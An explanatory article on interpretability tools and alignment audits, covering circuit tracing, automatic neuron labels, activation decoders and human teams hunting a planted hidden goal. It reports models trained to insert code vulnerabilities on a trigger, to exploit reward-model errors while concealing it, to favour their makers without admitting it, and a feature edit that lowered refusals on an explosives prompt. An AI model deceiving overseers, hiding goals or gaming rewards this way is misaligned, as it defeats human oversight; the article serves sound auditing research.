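# Human-in-the-loop and automated interpretability tools, and the case for human understanding

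## Where people stand in an interpretability tool

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model produces its outputs, especially by examining its internal workings. The field exists because nobody designs those workings directly. The developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose a body of text and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Safety researchers want to know what it learns because a model can behave well in tests for reasons that will not hold elsewhere.

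In the 2010s researchers did much of their interpretability work by eye. They examined single neurons, the smallest units of a network, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. By 2024 they were finding millions of candidate patterns in one model, far more than anyone could read through, and programs took over part of the work. Interpretability tools now differ widely in how much of it they leave to people.

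### What the tools look at

A language model splits a text into short pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the lists. One part of each layer carries information from earlier words to later ones, and another reworks the information at each position. The internal numbers a model computes while processing an input are called its activations. They change with every input, unlike the settings fixed by training. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can copy the activations, or alter them and see what happens to the answer.

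A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a topic or an intention. Barez and colleagues also expect a feature to have effects: turning it up or down should change the model's behaviour in the matching way. On the standard view single neurons make poor features, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. It converts a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from *z*. In the basic version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

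‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list D(*z*). The second grows with the total size of the entries in *z*, so every active feature adds a penalty, which λ scales. The result is a large dictionary of unnamed patterns, and a person or program still has to work out what each one stands for.

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out one task. Researchers draw it as a diagram in which the nodes are components or features and the arrows show how information flows. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads, which move information between words, work together to let a model continue a pattern from its prompt.

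White-box tools use a model's internal numbers, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs, such as a tester's questions and the model's answers. Black-box testing is quick and cheap, and it works on a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's website. But two models can give the same answers for different reasons, and black-box testing may not reveal the difference. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was present.

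*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours and an investigator agent, an AI agent that plans and carries out an audit. The agent did best with black-box tools, so white-box tools are not better in general. People and programs can both read activations and transcripts, so either can use both kinds of tool.

### Six steps

An investigation of a model's safety has six steps, whatever the tool. A person or an automated system chooses the question, forms a hypothesis, runs a test, reads the result, reaches a verdict and acts on it.

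Petri, a black-box tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, divides the work of evaluating a model between people and programs. Anthropic describes a manual evaluation as one in which researchers state a hypothesis, such as that models resort to blackmail to preserve their goals, and design a scenario to test it. They then build the fake emails and software for the scenario, run the model in it, read the transcripts and add up the results. With Petri, researchers still supply the hypothesis and scenario, in a written instruction. An "auditor" model then builds the emails and software and converses with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores each transcript for traits such as deception. People read the transcripts that look most worrying. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models, and it has used Petri to assess every one of its Claude models since Claude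 Sonnet 4.5.

Programs can take the remaining steps as well. InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), forms a hypothesis about what a feature stands for, tests it and uses the numerical results to refine it. Programs can also judge explanations. In the classic pipeline for explaining features, one model writes an explanation and a second uses it to predict where the feature will be active. The pipeline accepts the explanation if the predictions match well and tries again if they don't. To automate acting on a model, Barez proposes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* an agent that would choose among editing methods, make a permanent change and check for side effects. A program can even take over part of choosing the question, because an investigator agent told to find whatever is wrong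 has to decide where to look.

The word "automated" applies to particular steps in a tool's use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses Automated Circuit Discovery, a program that finds the components that take part in a task. A researcher still has to define the task beforehand and work out afterwards what each component does.

The steps also depend on one another. A person who reads the twenty transcripts a judge model ranked worst forms an independent opinion, but a program selected the evidence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes the same situation in ordinary decision-support software, where a recommendation often rests on a series of smaller decisions the system has already made.

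### Doing the work and gaining the understanding

Who carried out the steps and who understands the model better at the end are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Human understanding is a person's ability to predict, explain and question what a model does, and someone can have a tool's assessment of a model without being able to do any of these things. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals. That definition does not require the ability to belong to a person, so a program could meet it.

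A researcher who traces a circuit by hand gains the understanding herself. She picks a task the model can perform and swaps activations between runs to find the components that matter for it. Then she guesses what each component does and tests the guess, repeating this until experiments support her explanation. The results can be surprising. Researchers who took apart a small model that did modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person might simply carry digits. The understanding may still be partial. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can approximate a model's average performance on a task well but its behaviour on a single example badly.

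With automatic feature labels, programs do the analysis and people read the results. A sparse autoencoder extracts the features, then a language model reads the passages on which each feature is most active and writes a label, for example that the feature responds to Python code for handling files. A person who browses the labels learns something about the model, if the labels are right. Barez, who writes that "interpretability without human empowerment is incomplete," wants to take this division of labour much further. In his main example, a doctor asks why a diagnostic system suspects iron deficiency, sees from the explanation that the system has made an assumption that does not fit this patient, and orders a correction, all without knowing how neural networks work. The explanation succeeds if it lets the doctor catch the error.

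People can also do a lot of work without understanding the model any better. Suppose a team labels thousands of chatbot answers as honest or deceptive and trains a probe to tell them apart from the model's activations. The work takes skill because probes need carefully chosen data, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. But a probe picks up whatever correlates with the labels, including accidental patterns in the data that play no part in how the model reaches its answer. If nobody inspects the probe, the team won't know what it is detecting. Many engineers would still call this a human-in-the-loop system. According to *Human In The Loop*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, the term in machine learning typically refers to people who annotate data or review a model.

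Programs also tune some methods for other programs to use. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent invent statistical models for tables of data. Ideally, researchers in this area check whether a model is interpretable by trying it out on people. Singh and colleagues replaced the people with a language model, which was given only a printed description of each statistical model and answered questions about it, such as what it would predict for a given input. The coding agent kept rewriting its designs to raise both their accuracy and the language model's score on these questions, and was instructed not to pause and ask a human whether to continue.

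One design passed 71 per cent of 157 held-out questions. It was nearly as accurate as the most accurate conventional method, which passed 17 per cent. Other AI agents then scored 8 to 73 per cent higher on a data-analysis benchmark with the new designs than with standard tools. The gain in usefulness is real, but the tests measure what a language model can follow, and a person might find the same printout easy or impossible to understand.

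### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's position come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished robots that use force only on human command (in the loop), robots that act under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and robots that act without human input (out of the loop). DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) uses nearly the same terms in discussing the US Department of Defense.

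The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" carry over fairly easily to the study of AI models. A person in the loop approves steps, and the investigation waits for that approval. A person on the loop watches a program work and can intervene. A person out of the loop neither approves steps nor watches the work, and at most receives the result. The result of a human-in-the-loop tool depends on a person reading, judging or deciding at one or more steps, while an automated tool goes from question to result without a person judging the steps between.

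People may have less control in practice than their formal role suggests. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. The EDPS similarly argues that a decision is in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody but frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

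"In the loop" is also ambiguous unless the loop is specified. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military AI, warns that "loop" can cover anything from high-level strategy to split-second operation. In a model audit, someone who signs the final report is in the loop for the verdict but may have had no part in the earlier steps. The power to approve or stop a step gives a person some control, but it does not guarantee that they understand what they are approving.

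### One question, three set-ups

Researchers have tested, for example, whether chatbots secretly favour one company. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) covers 21 models from 7 AI companies and 206 negative news stories about those companies. Only some companies' models played down their maker's controversies. *Value Leakage* (2026) used questions in which only the company's name changed. Claude models leaned towards Anthropic, GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models leaned slightly against their own maker, Google. Asking the chatbots would not have settled the question, because the Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had influenced their answers.

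Imagine a researcher who looks into such a chatbot from each of the three positions.

| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Researcher | Researcher | Program, under a standing order to check new models for bias |
| Forming a hypothesis | Researcher | Researcher | Program |
| Running the test | Program, after the researcher approves each batch | Program, while the researcher watches | Program |
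| Reading the result | Researcher reads every answer | Program scores every answer, researcher reads the worst | Program |
| Reaching a verdict | Researcher | Researcher | Program, by a fixed threshold |
| Acting on it | Researcher chooses a remedy | Researcher chooses a remedy | Program adjusts the model until it passes |

When she is in the loop, she writes perhaps forty pairs of questions that differ only in the company's name. She reads all the answers, so she may notice when a question goes wrong. For example, one question in *Value Leakage* opens with a user who mentions a possible investment in an AI company, and a model might take this as a request to judge whether that company is a good investment. The answers could then differ because the model compared the two businesses fairly, not because it favors one out of loyalty. She can reword the question and try again. With white-box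 access, she can also look for a feature that represents the company, turn it down and see whether the tilt shrinks. She then knows how large the tilt is on her questions, which wordings bring it out and which other explanations she has ruled out. She can predict how the chatbot will answer a similar question and give reasons for the prediction, but she knows almost nothing about how it answers on subjects she didn't think to raise.

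On the loop, she can cover far more cases. *Corporate Loyalty* used 25 prompt templates, and every combination of story, template and model would come to 108,150 answers, too many for a researcher to read. She writes the instruction, monitors the run, stops it if the conversations drift off topic, and reads a few dozen transcripts with high scores. This gives her an estimate of the tilt across many situations and a first-hand understanding of the cases she read. For everything else she relies on the judge model. That is a particular worry here, because a judge from the favoured company might have the same tilt and score loyal answers as balanced. Reading only the highest-scoring transcripts would not reveal this. Barez and colleagues recommend that human experts review a random sample of automatic explanations, say 5 per cent, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged.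 The same precaution would help her.

When she is out of the loop, she receives a notice that the chatbot has passed. She knows that a program ran a test for bias and that the final score fell below the threshold, but not which company the program identified as a possible favourite, whether the chatbot favoured anyone to begin with, what the program changed, or whether the change removed the bias or only the signs of it that the test could detect. If the program kept good records, she could find out later by reading them. InterpAgent, for instance, keeps an audit trail that links each hypothesis to its tests and results.

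## Describing a model's internals by hand and automatically

A basic task in interpretability is describing what a neuron, feature, attention head or other part of a model does. Researchers first did this by hand, one part at a time. Programs then took over writing the descriptions, and later testing them. The newest tools let people ask questions about a model's activations and get answers in ordinary sentences. At each step, people read less of the evidence themselves.

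### Tracing a circuit by hand

The best-known manual analysis concerns the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to find which of the model's 144 attention heads are responsible. They picked this task partly because a simple rule solves it: list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

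To measure the behaviour, Wang and colleagues first filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each sentence, they subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of them.

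They called their main test path patching. For each sentence, they made a second version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Sam gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. They then ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sent along one route with what it had computed for the second version. If the score difference dropped sharply, the head had been sending important information along that route.

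The researchers worked backwards from the answer. Three late heads strongly favoured the right name and paid most of their attention to "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers then patched the routes into these "name movers" and found four heads that steer them away from "John". Patching the routes into those four revealed heads that detect a repeated name. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and the main groups match the steps of the simple rule.

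The rule did not cover some of the findings. When the researchers switched off all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Two more heads lowered the right answer's score, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. With every other head fixed at an average value, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's score difference. Every head in it contributed. They also tested whether the circuit was complete, in which case removing a set of heads from it should do the same damage as removing them from the full model. This held for random sets and for whole groups, but when they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original score difference. So the circuit performs the task much as the model does, but it leaves out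 other ways the model can do it.

The analysis let the researchers predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model rated the wrong name more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding another mention of John instead had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have found this trick without the circuit, given enough effort.

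This analysis covers one kind of sentence in one small model. The researchers skipped some checks on the repeat-detecting heads for lack of time. They also left out the parts of each layer that rework information at a single position, although the model cannot do the task without most of them. Still, a person who has done this work takes very little on trust, because she chose the sentences, saw each result and knows which checks are missing. But she depends on having chosen good comparison sentences. If Wang and colleagues had taken their average values from the original sentences, those values would still have shown that some name was repeated, and switching off the repeat detectors might have seemed harmless.

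Patching is the easiest part to automate. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) wrote ACDC, the program that Sharkey and colleagues discuss, and describe it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts at the model's output and works back through the connections. At each one, it substitutes the activation from a comparison sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change. If they change by less than a threshold, it permanently deletes the connection. In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a plausible year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

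Besides defining the task and interpreting the result, a person has to choose the comparison sentences and the threshold, and these choices matter a lot. On two tiny models whose workings were already known, ACDC did badly with ordinary comparison inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it substituted zeros. Someone studying an unfamiliar model has no known circuit to check the results against. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the "Mary and John" circuit from memory, so that circuit is no longer much use for checking results either.

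### Writing and scoring labels

Automatic labelling takes on the part that ACDC leaves to people, saying what a component responds to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard method at OpenAI. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of a larger GPT-2 model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe how it works:

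1. A program runs the model on 50,000 texts and picks out the 20 on which a neuron is most active.
2. GPT-4 reads these passages, with the neuron's activation marked at each word, and writes a short label.
3. A second copy of GPT-4 sees only the label and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word.
4. The program compares the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two lists. If *a* stands for the real activations, *s* for the predicted ones, and *ā* and *s̄* for their averages, then

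score = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. In an invented example, GPT-4 has labelled a neuron "dogs", and the text has five words.

| | The | puppy | and | kitten | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
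| Predicted from the label "dogs" | 0 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The real activations average 3.2 and the predictions average 2.4. The numerator is 47.6 and the two sums in the denominator are 62.8 and 57.2, so the score is 47.6 / √(62.8 × 57.2), or about 0.79.

That score is high, but the label is wrong about "kitten", where the neuron is almost as active as it is at "puppy". The neuron may respond to young animals, to pets, or to both dogs and something unrelated that happens to include kittens. The score doesn't show which. It would also be the same if every prediction were ten times too large, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Someone who sees only "dogs, 0.79", and not the passage where the kitten is immediately obvious, will probably use the neuron as a dog detector.

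Few real neurons did even this well. According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, just over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or more, about one in 300, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and scores were lower for larger models. Bills and colleagues also had a program search for other patterns in the activations that would be easy to label, which raised the average score in one layer from 0.147 to 0.718. Because the program selected these patterns for being easy to describe, the higher score does not show that they matter more to how the model works.

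A label of this kind says when a neuron is active, but not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might tell the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the label would be the same. Bills and colleagues had a second score for this problem. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed, then compared that with the change from using the neuron's average:

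ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted values) / (change with the average value)

Here a score of 1 means that the predictions can replace the neuron perfectly. The test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the published labels more strictly by checking whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that its label describes, and whether altering the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even the labels with the most confident scores had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts described.

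In the 2023 work, contractors wrote labels for comparison and scored others, and the team confirmed that people tended to prefer the labels with higher scores. These were checks on the method, so a user who looks up one neuron still has to trust that the 20 passages were typical, that GPT-4 identified the right pattern in them, and that the second GPT-4 interpreted the label as a person would. The user can also read the passages, which takes a minute or two per neuron.

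### Labels that an agent tests and revises

Labelling has become cheaper and better since then. In the 2024 talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presented a method that uses small open models to produce neuron descriptions at or slightly above human quality. Researchers also began to label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. But most of these labels still came from a single look at the most active examples, with no further search for cases that the label might miss.

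MAIA, an agent that studies image models and that Atkinson and Feucht also describe, starts with a question about a neuron, generates or edits pictures to test an idea, and uses the results to design its next test. For artificial neurons whose function the researchers had set, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those written by people.

InterpAgent, from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, does something similar for language models. For each candidate label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them all and grades the label on seven measures. Four rely on a language model's judgment, such as whether it can pick out the activating prompts from the label alone, and the other three are statistical comparisons. The agent then writes new versions of the label based on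 the measures where it scored worst. If two quite different labels score equally well, it reports that the feature has more than one meaning.

One feature had the label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Every version revised after testing added that the text was informal French, which anyone who can recognise French can confirm from a few passages. For another feature, the agent reported that it could not decide between code and equations or scientific writing.

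The overall results are less convincing. A revised label ranked first for about 64 per cent of features when GPT-4o mini did the revising, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each ranking included up to five labels, the original and the best one from each of four rounds of revision. If all five were equally good, a revised label would still rank first 80 per cent of the time. The Gemini and Claude figures are therefore close to chance, and the GPT-4o mini figure is below it. The agent also revised its labels to do well on the same seven measures used to rank them. The win rates therefore do not show that revision usually corrects a bad label, although the French example shows that it can.

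InterpAgent can also find features to label. Given groups of prompts, such as Spanish and non-Spanish text, it searches for features that are much more active in one group. In one trial, it found a feature connected with requests about explosives and reduced its activity. The model then refused less on a dangerous prompt, but still answered harmless questions normally and refused an unrelated illegal request. This is better evidence than a correlation because it tests what the feature does. However, the agent runs this test only when asked, and the results do not normally count towards a label's rank.

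InterpAgent's audit trail gives a person more to check than a 2023 label did, but she can't easily spot tests that the agent didn't run. If none of the 24 prompts mentions a kitten, the agent may keep the label "dogs" through every round even if it is wrong.

### Asking a model about another model's activations

Even with perfect labels, someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is hiding something would have to find the relevant features among thousands and piece together what they mean. They could skip this step by using an activation decoder, a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations.

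Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, compare the method to teaching a language model to answer questions about pictures, with activations in place of the picture. Training goes roughly as follows:

1. The researchers give the target model an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate, and a message from a user.
2. They copy the target's activations from one layer as it processes the conversation.
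3. They insert these into the decoder, which starts as a copy of the target, and add a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
4. They adjust the decoder until it gives the answer they already know from the instruction.

In some examples, the decoder receives activations only from the user's message, not the instruction. It then has to detect the instruction's effect on how the model processes later words.

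Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could handle almost any question. They kept the training conversations from *LatentQA* and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive. They also gave the decoder activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) and had it guess the tokens just before or after. This last task needs no human labels, so any text can supply more of it. In total they used about a million examples. To insert an activation *v* at a placeholder in the decoder's prompt, they add it to the placeholder's own activation *h*, after scaling it to the same length:

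*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The scaling lets the decoder accept activations from different layers, or even the difference between two models' activations.

A user can then ask an open question in plain English. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The Activation Oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. On a test with hidden instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. Its training had included no activations from models with extra training of this kind, so it was not repeating answers it had learned. It also needed only one question, whereas researchers had tuned earlier methods by hand for each task.

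The oracle's absolute scores were again low on another test. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food, and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. It answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models got more than 80 per cent right when the researchers asked them directly. That comparison is a little unfair, because a decoder is most useful when a model won't answer honestly, but someone who relies on the oracle will usually be wrong on questions like these. The oracle also gives no warning, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty, and it often answers when it has little to go on.

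### Where a decoder's answer comes from

A wrong answer from a decoder can sound as plausible as a right one. A decoder is a full language model with its own knowledge, and it can produce an answer in at least three ways. It can read something the target has computed. It can also infer the target's input text from the activations and answer from that, or answer from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested these possibilities. Earlier studies had asked decoders for facts such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary model the same questions and the original text, but no activations. The ordinary model matched the *LatentQA* method with Llama 3, at 64 per cent each, and beat it with Ministral, at 68 per cent against 61. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input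 text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as the decoder's on most tasks. High scores on such questions therefore reveal little about the target beyond what it was reading.

Answering from memory is a worse problem for someone checking a model. When Li and colleagues tested cases where the decoder had learned facts that the target had not, the decoder often answered with those facts. Suppose a target model has learned that a fictional person named Maria Silva likes pizza. A decoder that fails to find this in the activations might name a Portuguese dish instead, based on her name. That answer sounds reasonable, and a person who doesn't already know the right one can't tell it from a reading of the activations.

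The tests in *Activation Oracles* partly answer this objection, because the secret word and the invented facts appear nowhere in the text. They show that the decoder sometimes recovers information that isn't in the input text, but not whether it did so for any particular answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason these decoders are hard to evaluate. It also finds faults in two of the three training datasets, and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers at once.

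*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the answers traceable by putting a bottleneck between the activations and the decoder. For each token, an encoder with a dictionary of 32,768 concepts keeps only the 16 most strongly present in the activations. The decoder receives only these concepts and the question, not the activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

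The researchers trained the encoder and decoder on web text. The target model processed 32 tokens of a passage, the encoder compressed its activations for the last 16 into concepts, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens from those concepts. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder further on questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. They used an automatic labelling method much like the one from 2023 to describe every concept.

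In one test, Huang and colleagues told the target the answer to a question about a large prime number and called it a top-secret shortcut. When they asked how it had found the answer, the target tended to invent a clever mathematical trick, while the decoder was much more likely to mention the shortcut. In another test, they disguised dangerous requests as part of a dream. The decoder recognised what the target was about to do half of the time, and every other method did so less than 30 per cent of the time. But a bottleneck of 16 concepts can be too narrow. For a more complicated disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success.

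The bottleneck lets a person check which concepts were active when the decoder gave a surprising answer. The target's usual stated reason for refusing harmful requests is to keep people safe. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the target was more worried about the user or itself, its answers mentioned legal liability about half of the time. They looked at the active concepts and found that one, active in 48 of 50 cases, had a description that included "mentions of legal or formal contexts". That seems to support the decoder, but the same description lists full stops first and also covers references to future events, so the concept might be active in all sorts of text. The obvious check is whether harmless requests activate it too.

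In a stronger example, the target often outputs that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The decoder's explanations sometimes described the target as thinking about times and dates, and date-related concepts were active in more than 90 per cent of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake. That experiment changed the model's behaviour, so it is better evidence than the agreement of two descriptions.

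So a person who uses a Predictive Concept Decoder can check more than someone who uses an Activation Oracle, which provides only an answer. She still has to trust the encoder's choice of concepts and their automatic labels, which can be wrong in all the ways that "dogs" was. Barez adds that a flat list of 16 concepts does not show how they combine. Wang and colleagues could identify which head passed what to which other head, and no decoder answer includes that kind of detail.

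### A return to single neurons

Newer tools can also study neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* describes running InterpAgent on the neurons of a model built with unusually few connections. The agent found neurons that respond to particular elements of Python code, including some that researchers had already identified by hand.

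People who work with neurons don't have to trust a sparse autoencoder, which is an extra network. A person who reads a feature's label relies on the autoencoder as well as the labeller, and Barez and colleagues list among the autoencoder's weaknesses that its features can change from one training run to the next. Neurons are part of the model itself, so two people who study the same model will be looking at the same neurons, and either can check the other's description by reading the passages or by switching the neuron off.

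A neuron may have no short description. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that a neuron might represent many things, or something people have no words for, which would help explain the low scores. InterpAgent succeeded on an unusually sparse model, so its result does not show that the neurons of an ordinary model are easy to label.

A model can have readable neurons and still be too large for a person to read. Checking a label for every neuron in the GPT-2 model that Bills and colleagues studied would take more than two years of full-time work at one minute per neuron, and current models are far larger. In practice, a program will usually choose which neurons a person looks at. A neuron may also have a second, rarer function, and that function could be the one that matters for safety.

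People can thoroughly check a particular claim. For example, a program can flag neurons for dates as possibly involved in the mistake about 9.11 and 9.9. A person can then read the passages that activate those neurons, confirm that they are full of dates, suppress the neurons and see whether the model answers correctly.

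## Auditing a model with human teams and with AI agents

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has hidden or unintended behaviours or goals. It is needed because a description of one neuron or feature is not enough to show whether the whole model has a goal its developers never intended. Human teams and AI agents have both carried out such audits on models in which experimenters had planted a behaviour.

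Experimenters plant behaviours in a model so that they know what an auditor should find. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with a new chatbot, nobody can tell whether the chatbot is fine or the auditor missed something. With a planted problem, the experimenters can grade the auditor's report and compare one tool with another. However, a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. Models with planted flaws are called model organisms, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that how readable they are depends strongly on how the experimenters trained them.

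### Four human teams

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a goal in a language model and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The goal involved reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings because people cannot rate every answer a chatbot gives during training. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot might learn to seek high scores even where users would dislike the result.

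Marks and colleagues first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and abstracts about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, for example, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and mark down answers that advise seeing a doctor. The documents cited a fictional Oxford study as the source of the list. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors and to conceal that it was doing so.

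They also had to make sure that the model had learned a goal and not just 47 habits. Otherwise, they would have had no correct answer to compare the auditors' findings with. The model passed two tests. It exploited the five errors they had held back from training, and it sometimes exploited a completely new error after reading a news article about it.

The four teams knew none of this. They had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other odd behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to trace the habit to errors in reward models and name more than 90 per cent of those errors. Three teams had the model itself and a sample of its training data, much as a developer's own auditors would. The sample included 4.5 million texts, about 450 of them the invented documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model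 messages and read its replies.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and data, sparse autoencoders allowed | A feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and data, sparse autoencoders allowed | Features, and replies that the team had begun for the model | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model and data, no sparse autoencoders | Replies that the team had begun for the model, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
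| 4 | Messages only | Never found it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1 consisted of one researcher, in New York. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but this researcher found the invented documents after 90 minutes, before most of the team, who were in California, had woken up. The organisers then split the team so that the rest could carry on. The New York researcher had given the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked through the features it activated. One feature, almost 200 places down the list, had example passages that discussed errors in reward models.

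Team 2 took more steps. Its members chatted with the model, listed its oddities and found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film at the end of an unrelated answer. They followed similar features to some training transcripts that the organisers had not cleaned up properly, and used these to work out how to make the model reveal more. Finally, they gave the model a prompt listing all the oddities they had found, and the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model errors.

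Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies and let it continue, which often elicits information the model wouldn't otherwise give. After hundreds of samples, the team noticed repeated mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. They were about to search the data for those terms when they found an invented document by luck. They had seen a fictional "Carlos Mendoza" in one part of the data, searched for the name elsewhere, and found a document about a different Carlos Mendoza. The language models that wrote the documents tend to reuse a few names, and Marks and colleagues doubt that searching for a repeated name would work in a real audit.

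The teams also lost time on false leads. The model tended to add facts such as the atomic number of gold, because the invented documents said that reward models rate such facts highly. Some auditors searched these numbers for coded messages.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. It came close at times, as when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10 and the average answer was 8.5. But the team couldn't rule out the simplest explanation, that somebody had trained in each odd behaviour separately. Seeing the training data would have helped. In practice, Team 3 also studied the model only through its replies, so access to the training data probably made more difference than access to the model's internals.

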